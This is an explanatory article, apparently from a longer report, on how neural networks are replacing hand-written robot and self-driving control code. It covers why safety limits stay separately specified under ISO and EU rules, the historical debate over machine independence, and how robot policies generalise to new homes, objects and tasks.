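Figure has gone furthest in replacing the fast layers of a humanoid's control with neural networks. Its *Introducing Helix 02* (January 2026) describes three networks. System 2 processes the scene and the instruction and passes internal numbers to System 1. System 1 combines these with data from the cameras, fingertips and joints, and sets targets for every joint 200 times a second. System 0 turns the targets into actuator commands 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot balanced.

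Earlier robots usually had separate controllers for walking and handling objects, joined by a state machine that made the robot walk, stop, stabilise, reach, grasp and then walk again. Lifting something changes a robot's balance, and stepping forward changes what it can reach, so switching between controllers was slow and fragile. Figure says System 0, a neural network with 10 million weights, replaces 109,504 lines of its engineers' hand-written C++.

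Figure trained System 0 on more than 1,000 hours of human motion, converted into movements of the robot's joints, in over 200,000 parallel simulations. The network learned to follow recorded human motion in general, so engineers had fewer objectives to specify and did not write separate rewards for walking, turning and crouching. But people still had to choose the recordings, convert them, build the simulation and decide how to score the imitation.

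Figure's number counts only the lines its engineers removed, not the code they added for training, and the announcement does not mention drivers or the emergency stop. The Decoder notes that Figure gave neither error rates nor the number of attempts for its four-minute dishwasher video, so outsiders can't tell whether the network is more reliable than the C++ was.

Tesla made a similar change on many more machines. Its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving, needs a person to supervise it. According to Tesla's release notes, archived in Not Tesla App's *Update 2023.44.30.12 (FSD 12.1.2)*, version 12 is a single network trained on millions of video clips, and it replaced over 300,000 lines of C++ for driving on city streets. InsideEVs quotes Elon Musk as saying that version 11 had explicit code for roundabouts and that there is "basically none of that in version 12".

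The rollout began in late December 2023, according to the company update in Shacknews' *Tesla (TSLA) Q4 2023 earnings results and conference call transcript*. At first, it applied only to city driving. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla did not switch fully to a neural network until the end of September 2024, so written rules steered the cars on highways for about nine more months.

Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes a talk in which Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, explained the decision. The older design, with separate modules, was much easier to debug, but "codifying human values was really difficult". For example, a driver behind a double-parked van has to weigh a delay against the risk of crossing the centre line, and few people could write down exactly how much risk they would accept to avoid a given delay.

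During Musk's demonstration of version 12, which had no written rule for stop signs, the car slowed at a stop sign but rolled over the line without stopping. Elluswamy said Tesla's data showed that only 0.5% of people stop completely. In written code, the rule would need only one condition, that the speed must reach zero. A network that imitates drivers will roll through unless engineers select examples of full stops or add the rule some other way. People at Tesla still have to decide whether the car should obey the law or drive like Tesla's customers, but they now do so by choosing training data.

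### Waymo's learned driver and its checker

Waymo, whose cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, also used to rely on many small modules, such as one for pedestrians and another for traffic lights. It now uses a few large networks. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how they work together:

1. A sensor-fusion network combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. It outputs a list of objects, as well as internal numbers whose meaning it learned in training.
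2. A vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, interprets rare situations. If a vehicle is on fire ahead and the lane beside it is clear, this model can signal that the car should turn around anyway.
3. A third network uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and to propose a path for the car.
4. A separate validation layer checks the path before the car follows it.

Waymo trains the networks together, so an error in the proposed path also leads to corrections in the two networks that supply its inputs. But the networks also have to produce explicit objects and road features. This makes the system more complicated, but it lets the validation layer compute whether a path would hit something, which would be hard to do from internal numbers alone.

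Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the validation layer "AI-based" and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. The layer checks every proposed path against physical constraints and traffic law, and intervenes if the path breaks a limit or risks a collision. So training produces some of the software that enforces the limits, but the limits themselves come from physics and legislators.

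Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, are "not able to meet our safety bar at the scale that we operate". Rivals could still prove Waymo wrong, and Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) adds that the standards Waymo recommends favour the company, which has more than 15 years of testing experience.

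Understanding AI argues that both camps exaggerate the difference. If Waymo removed its sensor-fusion network, the rest of its system would look much like those of Tesla and the British company Wayve. Wayve presents its system as a single network, but its diagram contains a "safety expert sub-system" that it has not explained in detail. In all of these cars, people no longer write most of the driving behaviour, but the companies disagree about how much of the checking should remain separate.

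### Why safety functions tend to stay written

Safety standards give engineers strong reasons to keep a robot's limits outside its learned policy. ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, was last revised in 2025. It is built around safety functions that each do one narrow job, and it assigns most of them a performance level, a grade for how rarely the function may fail.

IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists some of the safety functions. An emergency stop is mandatory and by default needs performance level c. A protective stop, which halts the arm when a device such as a light curtain detects a person, needs the stricter level d. So does the reduced-speed function, which keeps the robot at or below 250 millimetres per second. A designer may choose a different level, but only after a more thorough risk assessment.

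Level d corresponds to fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, under a companion standard called ISO 13849-1. Validas, which sells software-testing services, notes that ISO 10218 leaves the rules for software to this standard and a similar one. For a written function, engineers combine the known failure rates of the electronics with a strict process for writing, reviewing and testing the code. A speed monitor suits this process well:

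```
if measured speed > 250 mm/s, or the two speed sensors disagree:
    stop the arm
```

An engineer can test both conditions and every value near the threshold, but nobody can do the same for a network with billions of weights that takes a camera image as input. One alternative is to measure how often the network fails. To show with 95% confidence that a function fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, a company would need about three million hours without a dangerous failure. A thousand robots running day and night would take four months, and the company would have to start again whenever it retrained the network.

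Keeping the safety function separate avoids most of this work. A reader who commented on the Understanding AI article says the driver-assistance company Comma.ai uses a learned model to steer and a small separate processor to check the messages that go to the car. According to the reader, only that processor needs hardware-level validation, so the rest can be built like a smartphone.

The part people write has grown here, even as it shrinks elsewhere. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the first part of the standard required just a few safety functions in its 2011 edition and requires more than 20 in its 2025 edition. The 2025 table of contents includes speed monitoring, limits on stopping distance and software-based limits on motion. However, the standard covers only workplaces that exclude the public (ISO, 2025), so it does not apply to a humanoid folding laundry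 in someone's home.

European law also discourages learned safety functions, though it does not prohibit them. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which applies to machinery from 20 January 2027, puts those with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" in a stricter category. An outside body must assess every product in that category, as the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains. A manufacturer can assess ordinary safety logic itself if it follows the recognised standards.

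The stricter treatment applies only to the learned system that performs the safety function. A company can therefore sell an arm with a learned policy and a protective stop coded by people without triggering the stricter treatment. If a trained network controls the stop, the company needs the outside assessment. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is open to dispute whether the term covers a network whose weights no longer change once the robot is on sale.

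The regulation also requires people to set the limits of the safety functions, which the manufacturer must do in its risk assessment. The machine may not change those settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even while it is learning. So a robot sold in the European Union may learn new ways to fold a shirt, but it may not raise its own speed limit.

The detailed requirements for AI in machinery are still undecided. A 2026 amendment removed machinery from the part of the EU's AI Act that applies directly. EUROGIP, a French workplace safety body, reports that the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. An explanatory note from the Northern Ireland Assembly lists what these requirements must reflect, including risk management, data governance and the reporting of serious incidents.

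An article in Social Europe criticises the change because AI already performs a growing number of safety functions that mechanical guards or people used to perform. This trend also suggests that written safety code may not be permanent. Factories may want learned protection because a camera with a trained network can distinguish a hand from a parcel, which a light curtain can't do. Waymo's validation layer is an example of learned protection on the road, though the machinery rules exclude motor vehicles.

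### Who writes the remaining code

The code that remains around a network doesn't have to come from people either. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. In April 2026, he put the share at 75%.

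Both companies sell coding models, and each measured its own code. Their figures show who produced the text of the code, but not who decided what to build, who chose between designs or how much work it took to find the mistakes. Pichai's figure counts code that engineers had approved, so people were still involved in the AI-generated part.

The figures also cover only new code, while robots run on a lot of old code. Suppose a company has 100 million lines written by people and adds 20 million in a year, 80% of them written by AI. AI has then written 16 million of 120 million lines, or about 13%. A robot's operating system, drivers and kinematics software have built up over decades, so even if people stopped writing code, most of what the robot executes would probably still be code they wrote for some time.

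A coding model could probably write everything in the inventory. The PD law fits on one line, and Astra has already written perception and planning tools for a robot arm. People could therefore gradually stop writing the software that robots run, even without further advances in robot learning. This would change little about responsibility, because the European rules require the manufacturer to assess the risks whether an engineer or a model wrote the code.

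### Lovelace and Turing

The question of whether machines can go beyond their instructions is older than electronic computers. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. Note G contains a step-by-step plan for computing Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears in many formulas. It also contains her famous remark that the engine has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". Her reasoning has three steps:

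1. The engine does only what people order it to do.
2. People can give an order only if they know how the task is done.
3. The engine therefore cannot find anything that people did not already know how to find.

This is correct for the Bernoulli plan, since Lovelace specified each of the engine's operations and their order. Her argument concerns dependence for behaviour, and it applies equally well to the conveyor cell. The second step of her argument fails for a trained network. Engineers know how to order a computer to reduce a loss. They don't know how to state the rule for finding the edge of a towel, but the trained network can still find the edge.

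Alan Turing answered Ada Lovelace's objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). To the version that says machines never do anything new, he replied that a person's original work may itself have grown out of what they were taught. Another version says machines can never surprise people. Turing wrote that they often surprised him, usually because he had not worked out all the consequences of what he had told them. He argued that it is a mistake to assume that someone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it.

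The reply that machines can surprise us is weaker than it looks, because a long program can surprise even the person who wrote every line of it. Turing makes a stronger argument at the end of the paper, where he proposes building a simple "child machine" and teaching it. He estimated that a program able to imitate a person in conversation would take sixty people fifty years to write by hand, and concluded that a faster method seemed desirable.

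Turing added that a teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the pupil. That describes a learned policy well, and it means that people no longer have to write the behaviour themselves. Turing's machine still depends on people for training, because a teacher gives it rewards and punishments. He also expected people to fix the rules by which the machine learns, while the rules it acquires would keep changing. Similarly, in a modern policy, the loss function is fixed and the weights change.

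### Wiener and Samuel

The dispute moved from behaviour to goals in 1960. The mathematician Norbert Wiener published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* in the journal Science, partly in response to a program that played checkers. Arthur Samuel of IBM had written it, and after some hours of practice it could beat him. Wiener's argument runs as follows:

1. A machine that learns can go beyond some of the limits of the people who designed it.
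2. It may also act much faster than people can follow and judge what it is doing.
3. People may therefore notice that they gave it the wrong goal only after it has done harm.
4. So they must be quite sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

Wiener denied that such a machine depends on its designers for its behaviour, but he assumed that it depends on them for its objective, and he saw the danger in that dependence. His second step is also a warning about limits. A limit that takes effect automatically is more useful than one that relies on a person noticing a problem. If a person needs half a second to press the emergency stop, an arm moving at one metre per second travels 50 centimetres before the button is pressed. At the 250 millimetres per second of the reduced-speed function, it travels 12.5 centimetres.

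Samuel replied in the same journal a few months later under the same title, adding the words "A Refutation". He wrote that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that a machine does nothing until somebody tells it how to proceed, and that any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He concluded that the machine never develops a will of its own, however far this process is extended.

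Samuel's claim that everything was "put in" sounds like Lovelace, but he can't have meant that he had put in the winning moves, since his program had beaten him. He wrote in his 1959 paper that the program started with the rules of the game, a sense of direction, and an incomplete list of features that might matter, such as having more pieces than the opponent. The program learned through practice how much each feature counted. His claim is therefore about the objective and the training, and he and Wiener did not really disagree about behaviour.

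Samuel's argument is strongest for a robot that learns from rewards alone, since a programmer wrote the reward and the learning rule. But it doesn't resolve Wiener's worry that the code people write can differ from what they meant. If a walking robot earns points by hopping on three legs, then in Samuel's sense the hopping came from the person who wrote the reward function, even though nobody wanted it.

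The argument is less convincing for a policy that starts from a language or video model. When RT-2 carried a can to a picture of Taylor Swift, it drew on text and images that millions of people had made for other reasons. The ability came from people, but no programmer had intended it or worked out rules that would produce it.

If a goal set by a person counts as dependence, no useful robot could ever be independent, since a household robot, for example, is supposed to do what its owner wants. An employee who takes instructions from a manager would also count as dependent. Behaviour and running software matter for whether robots will still need programmers, while objectives and limits matter for who controls the robots and answers for them.

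### Sutton and Brooks on the written part

Learning may not keep replacing hand-written control. The best-known argument that it will is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning. Sutton looks back over seventy years of AI research and finds the same pattern in several fields. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helps at first and satisfies the researchers, but progress levels off, and eventually a simpler method that can use far more computing power overtakes their program.

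Sutton's examples include chess, where massive search beat programs based on human strategy, and speech recognition, where statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, learned networks replaced programs that researchers had written to look for edges and other features. Sutton says two methods, search and learning, keep improving with more computation, and he recommends that people build in only methods like these. Figure's 109,504 lines of code and Tesla's 300,000 fit this pattern closely.

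Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He argues that the successful systems still rely on human ingenuity, but in different places, because researchers replaced one kind of hand-built knowledge with another. The networks that had transformed image recognition were convolutional, meaning people designed their first layers to treat an object the same way wherever it appears in the image. People also designed the rest of each network's structure and assembled the huge labelled datasets it needed.

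Brooks also pointed out that Sutton's pattern depends on computing power becoming exponentially cheaper, and that this trend was slowing. Large networks use far more energy than the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, and they need far more examples than a child does. He added that the special chips designed to keep computing costs down are a product of human ingenuity.

Part of Brooks's case has weakened. Researchers have since shown that networks without convolutional layers can match or beat convolutional ones when they have enough data, so some of the structure he cited was optional. Fan and colleagues removed another piece when they built a VLA without a separate vision encoder. His argument about computing demands has held up better in robotics, where the network has to respond within a fraction of a second. Waymo found vision-language models too slow for real-time control, so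 its engineers added a faster network. People also devised the division of work in π0 and GR00T N1, for much the same reason.

The two essays are mostly about different kinds of dependence, so they conflict less than their titles suggest. Sutton predicts that people will specify less and less of what a system does, and so far this has held for robots. Brooks correctly observes that people still do a great deal of work on training. His point would weaken if models took over this work too, as NVIDIA's coding agents have begun to do. Designers may also keep some parts written by people for practical reasons, such as those Ken Goldberg gives for combining learning with conventional engineering.

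Tesla and Wayve cite Sutton's essay as a reason to expect a single network to work best, according to Understanding AI. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov says a few large components are better than many small ones, but that "there is no consensus yet if it should be one component".

Sutton's argument is about why learned systems become more capable than hand-written ones, so it has little bearing on limits. Engineers write a speed limit so that they can verify it, and regulators require one however capable the robot is. Cheaper computation could make learned safeguards good enough to certify. A network might then enforce the limit, but people would still have to choose the number.

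## Tests of generalisation to new places, objects and tasks

Training can set a robot's behaviour without anyone specifying it in code. But people still have to prepare the robot for each new home or task unless its policy also works in cases missing from its training data. A video of a robot tidying a seemingly unfamiliar room is weak evidence that its policy does, because viewers can't tell whether engineers had already recorded data in that room, how many attempts failed, or whether someone off camera told the robot what to do next. Epoch AI, a research institute, finds that most demonstrations show robots fine-tuned for particular tasks in particular settings, and advises against assuming that a skill transfers without a test.

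### What a sound test needs

To test a claim that its robot can clear the dishes in any home, a company has to hold some homes out, which means excluding every recording made in those homes from training. This takes care, because developers often train new models on recordings of earlier tests. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 on many such recordings but left out the ones from their tests of generalisation. The company also has to freeze the model's weights before the test. If engineers adjust the model after watching the robot fail in a test home, the results of its next attempts will partly reflect those adjustments.

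The test also needs a comparison. If the robot clears 60% of the dishes in a new kitchen, it may have failed on the rest because the kitchen was unfamiliar, or it may be bad with dishes everywhere. The company can find out which by also testing the robot in a familiar kitchen, or by training a second model on data from the test homes and comparing the two.

Robot tests often consist of ten attempts per task, so chance can strongly affect the results. A robot that succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. Testers need about 80 attempts with each policy to distinguish one that succeeds 80% of the time from one that succeeds 60% of the time.

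Results also depend on how testers score the robot's attempts. A success rate counts only attempts in which the robot finished the whole task, while a progress score gives partial credit. If a kitchen has four dirty plates and the robot always puts three in the sink, its progress is 75% and its success rate is zero. Ai and colleagues gave a robot driving through a self-closing door one point for opening the door, one for getting far enough inside for it to close, and one for not bumping into the frame. A robot that opened the door and then got stuck would score 33%.

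A person can help a robot by taking over the controls, naming each step, or putting a dropped plate back on the counter. Testers need to report all such help. They may also favour their own model in unclear cases if they know which one it is. RoboArena, which Pranav Atreya and colleagues introduced in 2025, reduces that risk. People at seven universities choose a scene and a task, run two policies on it without knowing which is which, and decide which one did better. The first round included more than 600 such comparisons among seven policies. Developers can't prepare for scenes that strangers choose, but the result is a ranking, and the best policy in a weak field may still fail often.

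No single score covers every kind of novelty. *MESA* (2026), for example, is a framework for testing compositional, semantic and spatial generalisation (roughly, new combinations of skills, new meanings and new arrangements).

### New homes

Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three real homes and scored three chores: putting items in a drawer, clothes in a laundry basket and dishes in a sink. They averaged progress over ten attempts and found that the robots consistently did well in each home.

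The π0.5 experiment in mock kitchens and bedrooms is more informative because it includes a comparison that most demonstrations lack. The researchers trained versions of the model on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, none of them the test rooms. Each version trained on the same number of distinct examples, so those with more locations had fewer examples from each. A control model trained on data from the test rooms. Scores generally rose with the number of locations, and the 104-location version did about as well as the control. Being in an unfamiliar home therefore barely reduced the robot's performance on these chores, which also included making a bed, but this doesn't show that it did them reliably.

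Another model learned from the robot's recordings in the test rooms but had no earlier training on data from other robots or the other sources. It did significantly worse than the version that had this earlier training but had never encountered the rooms.

In some homes, the robots still struggled with unfamiliar drawer handles and with cabinets that were physically hard to open. An arm sometimes blocked the camera's view of the spill it was supposed to wipe, and the model sometimes opened and closed a drawer repeatedly while putting things away.

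Ai and colleagues later tested π0.7 in four new kitchens and two new bedrooms. They gave it 14 jobs, each a sequence of three to six instructions, and measured the share of instructions it followed correctly. It did much better than π0.5. But people had already split each job into steps, so this mainly tested whether the robot understood and carried out short requests in a cluttered room.

Figure's trial in September 2026 covered more homes and used a stricter score. According to the company, its Helix 2.5 model completed the whole chore in 56% of attempts across thirty unfamiliar homes, compared with 9% for a version that had no broad training (pretraining) before it learned the chores. At 56%, a robot that made the bed every day would fail about three times a week. If a chore consisted of ten equally hard steps and the robot couldn't repair its mistakes, 56% would mean a success rate of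 94% per step, and 9% would mean 79%.

Comparing the 56% with the 9% shows how much pretraining helped, but not how much the unfamiliar homes lowered the success rate. Measuring that requires Helix 2.5's success rate in familiar homes. If that is also about 56%, then Figure has the same result as Physical Intelligence, and the remaining failures come from the chores rather than the unfamiliar homes.

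### New objects

Black and colleagues also asked π0.5 to pick named items of familiar and unfamiliar categories from a kitchen counter and put them in a drawer or sink. Physical Intelligence gives these results for the full model and for versions that lacked one source of training data:

| Training data | Familiar category: picked the right object | Familiar category: put it in the right place | Unfamiliar category: picked the right object |
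|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86% | 83% | 94% |
| Without images and text from the web | 86% | 82% | 80% |
| Without laboratory recordings of other robots | 74% | 67% | 67% |
| Without recordings of fixed arms in many other homes | 66% | 57% | 33% |

The two groups of objects were probably not equally hard, since it would be strange if unfamiliar things were easier to pick out. Comparisons down a column are safer. Web data made no difference for familiar categories but added 14 points for unfamiliar ones, which fits the idea that the model learns from the web what things look like. The recordings from other homes mattered even more. Without them, the robot picked the right unfamiliar object only a third of the time, even with all the web data.

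Instructions can also be worded in new ways. Earlier models could follow "pick up the spoon" but did much worse with requests like "pick up the object I would use to eat soup". π0.7 did better on these requests, and better still when a world model first generated an image of how the scene should look afterwards.

A gripper can pick up and place many household items with similar motions. An unfamiliar drawer handle may require a different pull, and handles were among the causes of π0.5's failures. These results are therefore much stronger evidence of generalisation to picking up new objects than to operating them.

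### New tasks and the air fryer

Ai and colleagues tried π0.7 on several short tasks for which they had collected no robot data, such as pressing the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a cooker, wiping headphones and spinning a desk fan. The model could often do them from an ordinary instruction. Across their tests, it succeeded 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks and new pairings of task and robot, and often more than 90% of the time on tasks from the training data, so it typically failed at least twice as often when the task or pairing was new.

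Longer tasks were harder, and the best-known example is cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer. ForkLog reports that such scenarios were not in the training data. The task itself was absent, but the data did include the few robot recordings of air fryers described earlier, as well as recordings of people with similar appliances. The Decoder reports that the model failed without guidance, whereas BusinessGhana calls its unaided attempt passable.

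The company's announcement explains the difference. Ai and colleagues report that when somebody simply told the robot to load the sweet potato, it made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. That is a failure if the score is whole-task success and partial progress otherwise, so the two accounts mostly differ in what they count.

The robot did much better when a person coached it through the task with short instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer", which π0.7 turned into motion. Earlier models did very poorly even with coaching, because they couldn't follow such unfamiliar instructions. Coaching also worked for emptying the air fryer and toasting a bagel.

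The developers then trained the network that splits tasks into steps on the instructions from the coached attempts, and it directed the robot about as well as the person had. This shows that a person can teach a robot a five-minute task by talking to it, without teleoperation. The unassisted performance is not zero-shot, however, because part of the system had by then been trained on the task.

On the household chores that π0.5 had trained on, an expert who chose every step for the robot did no better than the model's own choices. With the air fryer, coaching π0.7 through the steps made a large difference. Much of what π0.7 lacked was therefore the right sequence of steps, which general language models are fairly good at supplying. The motions were closer to things it had already practised.

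Nobody can yet predict from the training data which new tasks a robot will be able to do, so a household would have to find out by trying them. Lucy Shi, a researcher at Physical Intelligence, told a reporter that it is very hard to trace where the model's knowledge comes from "or where it will succeed or fail".

### A new robot body

Ai and colleagues compared π0.7 with human operators at folding shirts using industrial arms on which no folding data had been collected. Ten of their most experienced teleoperators, with an average of 375 hours of practice on various robots, tried to fold a shirt with the same arms for the first time, without warming up. They succeeded in 80.6% of attempts, compared with 80% for π0.7.

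Each person had three tries, so the sample is too small to rule out a gap of ten points in either direction. The operators also used a remote control that the researchers describe as awkward with these arms, so the result doesn't mean the robot folds as well as a person does by hand.

π0.7 adapted its motions to the larger robots instead of replaying those of the smaller one. The smaller robot's operators often tilted its gripper to press the cloth against the table, while π0.7 approached from straight above with the larger arms, which suits their position. In another task, the smaller robot needed one arm to hold a bag open and the other to put a shirt inside, but π0.7 used a single industrial arm to reach in from above. All of these robots had grippers with two parallel jaws, though, so the trials don't show that a skill would transfer to a hand with fingers.

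### Learning from one demonstration

A robot that fails at a new task would still be very useful if its owner could teach it by showing it the task once. In August 2026 two start-ups, Generalist and Skild, claimed that their models can learn a new task from a single demonstration. Such a claim can mean that the company fine-tunes the model on the demonstration, or that it leaves the weights unchanged and adds the demonstration to the model's input. The robot may also largely copy the recorded motion, which works only if everything is in nearly the same place as in the demonstration.

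Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve, Don't Retrain*, measured how much of a robot's success on new tasks copying can explain. They trained a world action model on five simulated tasks, each recorded with two types of robot, and then froze it. For five new tasks, the software had demonstrations from only one type, and the other type had to perform the tasks. At every step, the software searched the demonstrations for the moment most like the current scene, and the model adjusted the recorded motion to suit the second robot's arms.

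| Method | Success on five new tasks |
|---|---|
| Model without the new demonstrations | 4.0% |
| Playing back the closest demonstration, with no learned policy | 26.0% |
| Trained model that adjusts the demonstration | 31.5% |

The demonstrations raised success by 27.5 points, and simple playback accounts for 22 of those points. The trained model helped more on the five tasks it had practised, where it reached 43.5% and playback reached 25.5%. Reports of one-demonstration learning should therefore include a playback baseline, and the objects should start in different places from where they started in the demonstration.

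In a simpler test, Park and colleagues had a simulated pusher turn a T-shaped block to a given angle. The model had been trained on only two angles, 45° to the left and to the right. On seven other angles, demonstrations raised its success rate from 6.0% to 34.9%. Success at an angle often improved before the researchers added a demonstration for that angle, so the model was combining neighbouring examples to some extent. Even with demonstrations, it still failed about two times in three on a task in which only the angle varied.

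### Skills that developers train on purpose

In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a "Humanoid Olympics" of ordinary chores that robots could not yet do well, with events for doors, laundry, tools, fingertip work and wet or greasy jobs. Physical Intelligence fine-tuned its model on hours of new recordings for each of several of these tasks and reported an average success rate of 52%.

Unlike the air-fryer trial, the challenge therefore shows how quickly a company can add a difficult skill once it decides to. Reaching 52% after a few hours of recordings is impressive for tasks that had seemed out of reach, but a general-purpose robot is supposed to manage without such preparation. π0.7 later matched fine-tuned models, without separate fine-tuning, on three of the chores: making a peanut butter sandwich, turning a shirt the right way out and driving through a self-closing door. However,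 its general training data included these tasks.

### Small changes that break a policy

π0.5 can work in a stranger's kitchen, yet similar models can fail when a camera is moved. LIBERO-Plus, which Senyu Fei and colleagues published in 2025, changes one thing at a time in a popular set of simulated tasks: the layout of the objects, the camera's viewpoint, the robot's starting posture, the wording of the instructions, the lighting, the background or the image noise. Modest changes reduced success from about 95% to below 30%, and the models were most sensitive to the camera's viewpoint and the robot's starting posture.

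Rewording the instruction made little difference, which sounds like good news. But further tests showed that the models tended to ignore the instruction altogether.

One reason for the contrast with π0.5 is the training data. Developers usually fine-tune a model on the demonstrations that come with these simulated tasks, which show each task from the same fixed cameras. The model can't learn from them that a mug may appear in a different part of the image because the camera has moved. Black and colleagues had recordings from about a hundred homes, where the views differed constantly. LIBERO-Plus shows that a model can score 95% with almost no generalisation, and that a company which fine-tunes a broad model on narrow data may lose that breadth, but it doesn't show that VLAs must be brittle.

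### Long chores in simulation

The BEHAVIOR challenge of 2025 tested robots on 50 simulated household tasks, including cleaning, storing and cooking. Developers had 200 demonstrations of each task, so the tasks were not new, and only the starting positions of the robot and the objects varied between attempts. The winning team, the Robot Learning Collective, built its policy on π0.5 and reported a score of 26%, including partial credit. The score was low even though the challenge required less generalisation than the tests in new homes. The tasks involve more steps in the right order, over longer distances, than putting dishes in a sink.

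Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026) reran the winning policy in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, using its published weights, the official software and the same random seeds. Its scores differed from the posted ones on most tasks, and on three of them by more than 27 percentage points. The simulator does not produce exactly the same pictures each time, and the researchers suspect that small differences in light and shadow changed what the policy did. Results also varied widely between attempts at the same task, and in about half the tasks, attempts tended toward complete success or complete failure.

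Eight robotics experts then reviewed 500 videos to find out why the policy failed. Failed grasps were the most common cause. A book lying flat on a table has no edge to grip, so the robot has to slide it to the edge of the table first, but the policy often didn't do this. It also misjudged distances. Collisions were frequent, and nearly always involved something other than the object the robot was handling, even though the rooms were not cluttered.

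Other failures were mistakes about what to do. The robot picked up an object in each hand and then had no hand free to open the cabinet. In some attempts it mixed up two tasks it had been trained on through demonstrations, and put a chicken on the shoe rack or a shoe in the fridge.

Rasouli and colleagues argue that even the 26% may flatter such policies, because the challenge checks only where the objects end up. A robot gets full credit for a mug in the cabinet even if it dropped the mug on the way. They propose a score with two extra conditions:

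$$sQ=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\,p_i\,h_i$$

Here *N* is the number of goals, and *g*ᵢ is 1 if the robot met goal *i* and 0 if it didn't. The factor *p*ᵢ becomes 0 if something that should stand upright leans by more than 30°, and *h*ᵢ becomes 0 if the robot dropped or mishandled the object. The original score is the same sum with only the *g*ᵢ. In one example, a robot must put three appliances in a cabinet and close the door. It puts all three away but leaves the door open, so its original score is 3/4. If it also drops one on the way, its safety score is 2/4.

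Another version of the score also counts objects that the robot uses but doesn't have to deliver. Suppose a robot meets four of six goals while packing food but knocks a chopping board to the floor. This version adds the board, which earns no point, and one other such object, which earns one, so the robot gets five points out of eight, or 63% instead of 67%. That seems a small penalty for something a family would notice. Both scores leave out everything that isn't part of the task, so breaking a vase in the hallway wouldn't lower either of them.

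### Shortcut learning

A VLA that ignores the words in a familiar scene shows shortcut learning, in which a network gets the right answer in training by relying on something that happens to accompany that answer. Besides swapping the trash and the dishes, Ai and colleagues tested for this with a fridge and a microwave. They had collected recordings of robots moving food from the fridge to the microwave, but none of the reverse, and then asked π0.7 to move food from the microwave to the fridge.

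The training loss explains why networks take the shortcut. Suppose a share *p* of the recordings in such a kitchen go from fridge to microwave, and the rest go the other way. At the moment when the robot has to choose, taking account of the instruction can lower the average loss by at most

$$-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

If the recordings are split evenly between two tasks, using the instruction lowers the loss by 0.69, so training strongly pushes the weights towards using it. The reduction falls to 0.06 if 99% of the recordings show the same task, and to zero if they all do. It also applies only to the first moments of a recording, because once the arm is reaching into the fridge, the image shows which task is under way. At 50 rows a second, if the choice becomes visible after half a second, only 25 of the 3,000 rows in a one-minute recording train the network to use the instruction.

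More recordings of the same kind don't help, because they don't change *p*. Developers can record both directions, but not for every pair of tasks in every scene. π0.7 completed the reversed task mainly when the world model generated an image of the goal. The world model had been trained on images from the web, so it could generate a picture of food inside a fridge from the instruction alone. This gave the VLA a target image that conflicted with its habitual action.

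Shortcuts can also make the results of a generalisation test look better than they should. A robot told to put dirty dishes in the sink in a new kitchen may do so only because it sees dishes and a sink, without using the instruction. A better test is to put several possible jobs in view and ask for an unlikely one.

### Which kinds of novelty robots can handle

The trials don't support one answer for all five kinds of novelty.

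| What is new | How well current robots cope |
|---|---|
| Place | Well, for chores of a few minutes that they have practised in many other homes |
| Object | Well for picking up and placing ordinary items, less well for unfamiliar handles and cabinets |
| Position | Well after varied training, but badly after training on narrow data or in long chores |
| Task | Often, if the task is short; long tasks need a person to supply the steps |
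| Robot body | Partly, with evidence mainly from arms with two-jawed grippers |

Some of the worst results come from changes in position, even though these look like the easiest kind of change. This is probably because how varied the training data is matters more than which kind of novelty a test contains. A policy trained on a single camera view can fail when the camera is moved, even though one trained in a hundred homes can manage in a new home.

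Other differences remain largely untested. None of these trials measured how well a robot works while children or pets move around it, or in a household that changes over months. They also didn't test a robot on a full day of unfamiliar tasks with nobody choosing the steps, which is what open-ended work would require.

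## Training data: how much there is and what more of it buys

The robots that coped best with unfamiliar homes had trained on recordings from about a hundred other homes. Recording more is an obvious way to improve them further. How much they can improve this way depends on how much data developers can collect and how much each addition helps.

### The 100,000-year gap

Ken Goldberg, the Berkeley roboticist who hopes AI-written code can complement VLAs, thinks robotics is severely short of data. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need on the order of 100,000 years to read or view all the text and images used to train large vision-language models. A rough calculation for text alone gives a similar result. Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, or some 11 trillion words.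 Reading them at 240 words a minute, day and night, would take about 90,000 years.

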